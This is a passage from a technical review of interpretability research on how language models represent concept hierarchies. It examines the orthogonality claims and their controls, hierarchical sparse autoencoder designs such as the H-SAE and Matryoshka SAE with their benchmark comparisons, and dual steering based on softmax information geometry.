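Kiho Park accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines, but disputed the result for emotions. The critics had not plotted an estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. Joy words fell near zero on the sadness axis, as Theorem 4 predicts for every word outside the sadness category. In this theory, moving from sadness to joy means adding the vector joy − sadness. The critics still worried that coordinates in which opposites look unrelated would be a poor guide to steering.

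The revised paper compares the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference child − parent under several conditions. The cosine was close to zero for real pairs and far from zero when Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random category. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that high dimension alone doesn't produce the predicted right angle. If a child's vector and a supposed parent's vector are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the parent's vector and child − parent is about −0.71. For that angle to be a right angle, the child's vector must contain the parent's.

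Shuffling the unembeddings, however, left the cosine close to zero. A shuffled child category still contains a subset of its parent's words, so the arithmetic of the six-token example applies. The critics were therefore right that the relation can hold without semantic structure.

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child category's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 for shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for real ones.

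A rough calculation with averages explains the −0.2. Suppose the parent has n words and the shuffled word vectors are orthogonal with squared length L. The parent vector averages 0.7n of them, so its squared length is L/(0.7n). The child's sample overlaps only partly with the parent's, so the expected dot product of the two averages is smaller, L/n, and parent · (child − parent) is negative. The cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and about −0.19 if it has three times as many. This doesn't happen with real categories because their words share a large component, which any sample recovers.

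The new control thus shows that the right angles in Gemma-2B depend on something that real categories have and shuffled ones lack, but not that WordNet's subdivisions matter. A random third of the animal words would probably also pass as a "child" of animal, since its average vector would have about as large an "animal" component as the whole category's. That would fit the theory, in which any subset of a category is subordinate to it. The similarity between siblings is better evidence of structure among categories. Mammal and bird share few words, yet categories close to each other in WordNet had clearly similar vectors, and the similarity between siblings disappeared after shuffling.

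The cosines were close to zero after whitening, but not with ordinary dot products. Park and colleagues take this as support for the causal inner product. A sceptic could reply that the right angles result as much from the chosen coordinates as from the model.

### What remains open about polytopes

The new controls give much weaker support for the polytopes, since almost any four vectors form a tetrahedron in so many dimensions. Park replied that the contribution is giving the vectors definite lengths, and that in theory the words should gather at the corners. In the paper's plot, the words are somewhat scattered around the corners. The plot uses word lists that the researchers generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand, because WordNet divides animals into unfamiliar groups such as chordates. It has no accompanying score or shuffled comparison.

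The held-out words give some indirect evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. In a real category, they land near the end of the category's vector, which is a corner of the polytope. In a shuffled category they do not, even though the fitted vectors still form a polytope. Another researcher repeated the nonsense experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but they were closer to the centre than the ones for animals. Position may therefore be evidence of meaning even though shape is not. A proper test would measure how tightly held-out words cluster at the corners in both real and random categories.

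Even a simplex that passed this test could have another cause, such as neural collapse, which *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* discusses.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

If the right angles do reflect the categories, the reason may be which words appear near each other in text, as Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They measured how much more often than chance pairs of words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. This excess fell steadily with the distance between the words in WordNet. In their fitted curve, each extra step multiplies the excess by about 0.29.

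Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, produces vectors whose dot products approximate this measure. Suppose the dot products depend only on distance in a tree with two equal branches at every node. Swapping the branches below any node then leaves the dot products unchanged, so along each main direction of variation, the two branches have either matching values or values of opposite sign. Broad splits involve more words and account for more variance. The theory therefore predicts that words will have nearly equal values along the first direction, that the second will separate plants from animals, and that later ones will separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

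Nava and Wyart checked this on small trees of 15 words each, using up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting words. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted directions better than shuffled vectors did, with or without whitening.

They also repeated Park and colleagues' test with separate 70% samples, on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve. The cosines between parent and child − parent were again close to zero, though more variable than in Gemma. Words that are close in the tree have positive dot products, so a category's words share a component. The calculation with averages suggests that this is nearly enough to produce the near-zero cosines. The artificial vectors were built from distances in WordNet, so hierarchy was an input. The experiment shows that a smooth decline in similarity with distance is enough to produce the result, and the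 Wikipedia counts show that real text has such a decline on average.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not be evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchy. Their conclusion is compatible with the theorems, since Park and colleagues say that they derive the structure of linear representations and do not explain why models have them. The geometry may still reflect meaning, since words co-occur partly because of what they mean. But the conclusion makes right angles weaker evidence that the model uses "animal" and "mammal − animal" as separate parts in its computations.

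### Inner layers

Most SAEs work on inner layers, which Park and colleagues' whitening method does not cover. Nava and Wyart briefly checked the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model. They could still detect the predicted directions there, but the signal was much weaker.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* studies inner layers more directly. It covers four models and five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, the researchers learned a linear map from a child's representation to its parent's, for example from Osaka to Japan. They trained and tested the maps on separate branches. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They used only facts that the model answered correctly.

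In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the domain. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers subtracted one parent's vector and added another's, for instance replacing France with Germany as the model completed "Paris is part of". This made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases. The two success rates can differ widely. For organisms in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the maps found the parent 80% of the time on a set of examples shared by all four models, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time.

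The hierarchical information was concentrated in about 150 to 250 of the models' thousands of dimensions. Maps trained on one domain could often still identify parents in another, but interventions mostly failed there. The domains still had similar overall shapes, with an average distance of 1.88 between them on a topological measure, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary text. This is good evidence that inner layers represent hierarchies linearly. But the study did not measure the angle between a parent's vector and child − parent, so it did not test Theorem 8 in those layers.

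Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) also studied inner layers in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, examining how attributes relate to each other. They built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, from pairs of opposites and compared them with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words. In Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the positions of words on the axes correlated with the human ratings, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The angles between axes also predicted which ratings correlated in the survey. Three components explained more than 45% of the variation among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes had been orthogonal, three components would have explained about 9%.

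The angles also predicted the side effects of steering, since moving a word along one axis changed the model's ratings on others roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful, for example, also tends to make it softer. A thing can be both beautiful and hard, so the Chicago account would treat beauty and softness as separable concepts, and would say that a vector that changes both does not properly represent either. Kozlowski and Boutyline used ordinary angles and averaged differences between opposites, so their result doesn't rule out cleaner vectors for the same concepts, but it does show that a common way of making steering vectors fails to isolate them. Their axes are not categories within categories, so the result has no direct bearing on hierarchical orthogonality.

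### Language families and lattices

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) again used the causal inner product at the final layer. They examined all 28 pairs among eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in three models. Most pairs had a consistent direction, though it was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. The Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to the direction for "Germanic", with similar languages closer together.

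The tetrahedron is open to the same objection as the one for animals. Comparing it with a mixed group, such as English, Dutch, French and Spanish, would help show whether the family matters. Marinov and colleagues handle right angles more carefully. They acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can make most directions nearly orthogonal, so they look at which pairs depart from orthogonality. The departures followed known relationships between languages, which random vectors would not explain. Adding the language vectors shifted the odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the models' output.

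Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, describes hierarchy without relying on right angles. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding attributes makes the region smaller, so the region for a more specific concept lies inside the region for a more general one. This order is a lattice, meaning that any two concepts have a most specific common generalisation and a most general common specialisation.

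Xiong proves that such a lattice exists, but the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, including a meaningless one. As with polytopes, the evidence has to come from how well the lattice matches real categories. Xiong tested three models on five parts of WordNet, using attributes that GPT-4o chose and labelled. The directions recovered attributes with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) between 70 and 83, compared with 45 to 50 for random directions. Predicting which concept contains which was harder, with scores from 57 to 77. For plants in Mistral-7B, the method scored 57.1, below the 60.5 of a simpler baseline that used averages. Xiong used the models' last hidden states, so these results don't extend to inner layers either.

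*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also defines concepts as regions, but starts from the output layer. That layer divides the space into cells, one for each token, and a category is the union of its tokens' cells. A hyperplane can separate any two cells, whatever their tokens mean, so linear separation between single tokens is also weak evidence about what a model has learned.

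### What this means for SAE features

None of these experiments measured the angles between an SAE's dictionary vectors. Finding no right angles in a standard SAE would not refute the theory, even at the final layer, because the right angles in Gemma-2B disappeared under ordinary dot products. It is also unclear whether imposing right angles helps, since the orthogonality penalty in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* brought no obvious advantage on the unembedding matrix.

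## Sparse autoencoders built around a concept hierarchy

A standard SAE keeps its features in one flat list and has no way to record that "corgi" belongs under "dog". In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (June 2025), Mark Muchane, Sean Richardson, Kiho Park and Veitch proposed the H-SAE, an autoencoder that builds this relation into the network. They wanted to ease a trade-off in dictionary size, since a larger dictionary rebuilds activations more accurately but many of its features are too narrow to be useful.

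### How the H-SAE works

The design starts from the result that a specific concept's vector is the general concept's vector plus a second vector for what sets it apart, or corgi = dog + "corgi given dog". The H-SAE processes an activation x in four steps:

1. A top-level SAE computes the activity of every general feature and keeps the k most active. One of these might be "dog".
2. For each general feature that it keeps, a learned matrix maps x to a small subspace that belongs to that feature. This corresponds to the subspace that holds the polytope of dog breeds.
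3. A small SAE in that subspace keeps only its most active specific feature, which amounts to choosing one corner of the polytope ("corgi given dog").
4. A second matrix maps the result back to the full space, and the H-SAE adds all the parts together.

In symbols, with d_j for the vector of general feature j and z_j for its activity,

x̂ = Σ_j [z_j d_j + Up_j SAE_j(Down_j x)]

where the sum runs over the k general features that are active. A specific feature can only be active under its general feature, just as every corgi is a dog. This removes much of the incentive for absorption. In the earlier worked example, a sparsity penalty made "animal" plus "mammal − animal" more expensive than a single mammal vector. In the H-SAE, the limit k counts only general features, so each one brings a specific feature with it almost for free. But the top-level SAE can still learn a separate "corgi" feature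 beside "dog", and absorption can occur between those two.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_general‖² + 0.1 L_ortho + 0.001 L_sparse

The second term is the error from reconstructing x with only the general features. It makes these features meaningful in their own right, rather than only a way to turn on the small SAEs. L_sparse sums the feature activations at both levels.

L_ortho is based on the rule that steering one concept should leave causally separable concepts unchanged. Muchane and colleagues treat decoder vectors as steering vectors and encoder vectors as measuring vectors, and penalise the dot products e_i·d_j between one general feature's encoder vector and another's decoder vector. If these were all zero, running the encoder on d_j would activate only feature j. The penalty is meant to discourage redundancy, such as several features for "dog".

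The products can't all be zero, because the activations in these experiments have 2,304 entries and some of the H-SAEs have about 16,000 general features. The penalty also applies to concepts that are not separable, and as written it is very weak. The formula divides the root of the summed squares by the number of pairs, so if a typical product has size r, the penalty for m features is about r/m. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty achieves its aim, but they kept it because it reduced the number of features that never activate.

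### Tests on Gemma 2-2B

The researchers trained the SAEs on one billion residual-stream vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. They set k to 32 and gave each general feature either 16 specific features in 4 dimensions or 64 in 8 dimensions. The baseline was a TopK SAE, a standard SAE that keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero.

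The H-SAE explained more variance than the standard SAE at every size, and replacing the real activations with its reconstructions degraded Gemma's predictions less. The paper says the version with 64 specific features matched "the standard SAE with 32 top-level features" at a quarter of the compute. The 32 is almost certainly a misprint for 32,000, since an SAE with 32 features and k = 32 could use all of them on every token. The top level accounts for nearly all the compute, so a quarter of the compute implies about 8,000 general features, one of the sizes the paper uses.

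On that reading, the small SAEs add only about 6% to the compute used by the top level. But each general feature has its own pair of projection matrices, which gives this H-SAE about 2.3 times as many parameters as the standard SAE it matched. It also has up to 64 active features per token, 32 general and 32 specific, while the baseline has 32. The test therefore shows that the extra capacity takes little compute to run, but not that the hierarchy makes it effective. A flat SAE with k = 64 would be a fairer baseline, as would one that divides its features into groups with no general feature above them.

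The H-SAE had a lower absorption rate than the baseline on the first-letter test, and its rate rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. To test for redundancy, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German. They compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version and counted those that appeared in only one of the two languages, which gives a count from 0 (all features shared) to 16 (none shared).

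| Language pair | H-SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.45 | 9.77 |
| English and Spanish | 8.19 | 9.60 |
| English and German | 9.37 | 10.94 |
| French and Spanish | 5.75 | 7.17 |

This means the English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of their eight features under the H-SAE, compared with 3.1 under the standard SAE. The improvement is consistent but modest, and more than half of the features differed even with the H-SAE.

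The evidence that the levels form a meaningful hierarchy is a set of examples. One general feature responds to marriage, with specific features for divorce, engagement and weddings. Another responds to question words, with specific features for "what", "where" and "who". A third responds to the San Francisco Bay Area, with a specific feature for Stanford. Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area, so specific features are sometimes related to the general one by topic rather than by category.

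### How closely the design follows the theory

The subspaces are too small for the simplices that the theory predicts. A category with 16 values needs 15 dimensions and one with 64 needs 63, but the H-SAE gives them 4 and 8. The design also gives every general concept the same number of specific ones. It has exactly two levels, so it cannot represent organism, animal, mammal and dog as one chain.

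Theorem 8 suggests that a specific feature should be orthogonal to its general feature. No term in the loss requires this, but the second error term encourages it. If only one general feature is active and its specific features can correct any remaining error, the second term is smallest when z_j d_j is the perpendicular projection of x onto d_j, which leaves a remainder orthogonal to d_j. This is true whatever the features mean, so orthogonality in a trained H-SAE would be weak evidence for the theorem.

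The main experiments also apply a theory of whitened vectors at the final layer to unwhitened activations at layer 20. Muchane and colleagues did train some H-SAEs on Gemma's unembedding vectors, where the theory applies. For the token "Chicago", a feature for US states was active together with a specific feature for Midwestern states. A feature for cities was more active, but the specific feature selected under it, for Madrid, Barcelona and Tucson, had an activity of only 0.001. The H-SAE has to select a specific feature even when none fits, and on the unembeddings the selected one was usually weak.

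Some features remained hard to interpret, and the reconstructions were far from perfect. Muchane and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a fundamental limit of dictionary learning or whether further changes could bring much better results.

### Other ways to build in a hierarchy

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE makes assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can detect. The alternatives to the H-SAE make different assumptions about hierarchy.

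*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) keeps the flat dictionary and changes the loss. It orders the features into nested groups, from the first few up to the full dictionary, and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors. The first group must reconstruct the activation without the later features, so a general feature in that group can't rely on a more specific later feature to represent the same information.

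Using the vectors from the earlier example, suppose half the texts are about mammals, (2, 1, 0), half are about birds, (2, 0, 1), and the first group has room for one feature. The best choice is the average, (2, 0.5, 0.5), which has to be active for both. Later features can add the remainders, (0, 0.5, −0.5) for mammals and its opposite for birds. Both remainders are orthogonal to the average, again because of least squares.

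In a toy model with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues' SAE recovered the tree, while a standard SAE showed absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, their SAE reduced absorption but was slightly less accurate at reconstruction. Unlike the H-SAE, it doesn't record which specific features belong to which general one, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) add in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nothing ensures the same useful features reappear in different training runs.

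Protecting general features may also make specific ones easier to lose. If nested training fixes the parent's vector in the dictionary, Zhang's threshold for dropping the children's individual parts falls from α²k/(k − 1) to α², which halves it when two children are active.

The matching-pursuit SAE of *From Flat to Hierarchical* chooses features one at a time. It finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. The remainder is orthogonal to the feature just subtracted, which resembles the step from a parent to its child. But the method may not pick the parent first. If the dictionary contains unit-length features for both animal and mammal, the mammal activation has a dot product of 2 with animal and 2.24 with mammal. Matching pursuit therefore picks mammal first, which leaves no remainder, so animal does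 not activate. This may help explain why, in the tests on GPT-2 small in *Tree SAE*, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but did worse than a TopK SAE on splitting and absorption.

Two designs from 2026 learn explicit trees with more than two levels. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs of increasing size together and repeatedly assign each feature to its most similar parent in the next smaller SAE. They leave the 20% with the weakest matches unassigned. On Gemma 2-2B, the largest SAE scored 0.92 on an absorption test, against 0.84 for a standard SAE (higher means less absorption), and explained almost the same share of the variance. The method is also called HSAE, but its geometry differs from that of Muchane and colleagues' design. Its loss penalizes differences between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's contributions.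 If the corgi vector is the dog vector plus something else, the two can't match exactly, and the loss pulls the corgi vector towards dog. The penalty has a low weight, however, and a child can still be active without its parent.

*Tree SAE* lets a child feature activate only when its parent does, as the H-SAE does, but shows that this rule is not enough to make the pair meaningful. One feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat", so the activation rule alone made the political feature a child of the time feature. The paper therefore adds the condition that both vectors must point towards the child's concept, as identified by a separately trained probe. A true parent would meet this condition in Park and colleagues' geometry, because the child's vector contains the parent's. *Tree SAE* found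 more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs it tested, though many of its features never activated. Neither study tested the H-SAE.

### An independent comparison

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested it on image data. They trained six kinds of SAE on representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. The H-SAE had 6,137 features and the others had 6,144. Each was allowed 64 active features, which removes the H-SAE's advantage in that number. The table shows the percentage of variance that four of the designs left unexplained.

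| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| H-SAE | 11.5 | 26.5 | 21.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7 | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1 | 14.2 | 14.5 |

The H-SAE did worse than the flat TopK SAE on all three, which suggests that much of its advantage on Gemma 2-2B came from extra capacity. Grandien and colleagues also measured how often a child feature responded to a more coherent set of images than its parent. The H-SAE scored close to zero, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and they concluded that its hierarchy "lacks semantic meaning". The design guarantees that a parent feature is active whenever its child is, but the strengths of their activations were poorly correlated.

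This test put the H-SAE at a disadvantage because keeping the total at 6,137 features left room for only 361 general ones. With 32 of them active at a time, each was active on 9% of inputs on average, compared with 0.2% when there are 16,000. Features that broad may be hard to interpret regardless of the features beneath them in the hierarchy. The result is good evidence against the H-SAE when the dictionary is small, but weaker evidence about large dictionaries or text.

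For the flat designs, Grandien and colleagues built a hierarchy afterwards by linking pairs of features where one being active nearly always meant the other was too. Even the TopK SAE, which has no built-in hierarchy, gave sensible groups, covering about a third of its features. The deepest hierarchies came from a Matryoshka SAE that nests limits on the number of active features instead of dictionary sizes. It grouped birds together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren, 2025) had proposed giving groups of features different sparsity penalties, but this brought no meaningful improvement over TopK. Building a hierarchy into the architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that it makes sense.

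### Which distance should an autoencoder minimise?

The SAEs above all measure reconstruction error as ordinary Euclidean distance, which the Chicago account gives reason to doubt. Muchane and colleagues tested this on the unembedding vectors by training H-SAEs with and without whitening. With whitening, the features made sense. Without it, they were completely different and had no coherent meaning. Minimising Euclidean distance after whitening is the same as minimising

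(γ − γ̂)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ − γ̂)

for the original vectors, so an error counts for more in directions where the vocabulary varies little. The researchers conclude that a different objective can "massively improve interpretability", but they support this with selected examples and no scores.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, offer a more general answer for context vectors. They argue that two of these vectors should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. They measure the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. If A(λ) is the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum, the divergence from λ to λ′ is

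A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

For a small step δ, this is approximately ½ δᵀ Cov(γ | λ) δ, where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The same step can therefore change the predictions a lot in one context and hardly at all in another, so no single Euclidean distance can measure the change in every context.

If all next tokens are equally likely, Cov(γ | λ) in this formula equals Cov(γ), the matrix used for whitening. The causal inner product is therefore the correct local measure in that case and an approximation in all others.

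Each context also has a second set of coordinates, φ(λ) = ∇A(λ), which is the average unembedding vector under the current probabilities. Straight lines differ between the two systems. At the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in the original coordinates, an image model mostly generates pictures of a black-and-white dog, whereas at the midpoint in the second coordinates it generates an even mixture of black dogs and white dogs.

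This matters for steering. Researchers often train a linear probe β to detect a concept and then add β to λ. But β is a measuring vector, and Park and colleagues argue that it belongs in the second coordinates. Their method, dual steering, sets

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

In practice, the algorithm takes small steps Δλ that solve Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ. The causal inner product converts measuring vectors into steering vectors in the same way, but uses the fixed matrix Cov(γ) in every context. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the local covariance Cov(γ | λ) is close to zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution, so the algorithm adds a small constant to the diagonal of Cov(γ | λ).

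Dual steering finds the context vector whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions, among all vectors that give the probe the same reading. The researchers prove that it also disturbs unrelated concepts least if two conditions hold. The output probabilities must separate cleanly into the target concept and everything else, and the probe must be accurate everywhere the method steers, which real probes rarely are.

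In tests on Gemma-3-4B and the image-text model MetaCLIP-2, dual steering generally preserved unrelated predictions better than adding β directly. In steering MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs, for example, adding β directly made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result temporarily, while dual steering moved straight to dogs. The gap was smaller when β was the average difference between context vectors with and without the concept. Adding that β directly often kept the divergence low too, though it could still reorder unrelated tokens.

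Park and colleagues leave inner layers to future work. An SAE could apply the same idea there by minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original activation and with its reconstruction. Muchane and colleagues measured something similar when they replaced Gemma's activations with reconstructions, but they didn't train the H-SAE to minimise it. This would require running the rest of the model at every training step. The SAE could also discard information that the model needs for later tokens but that doesn't affect the next one.
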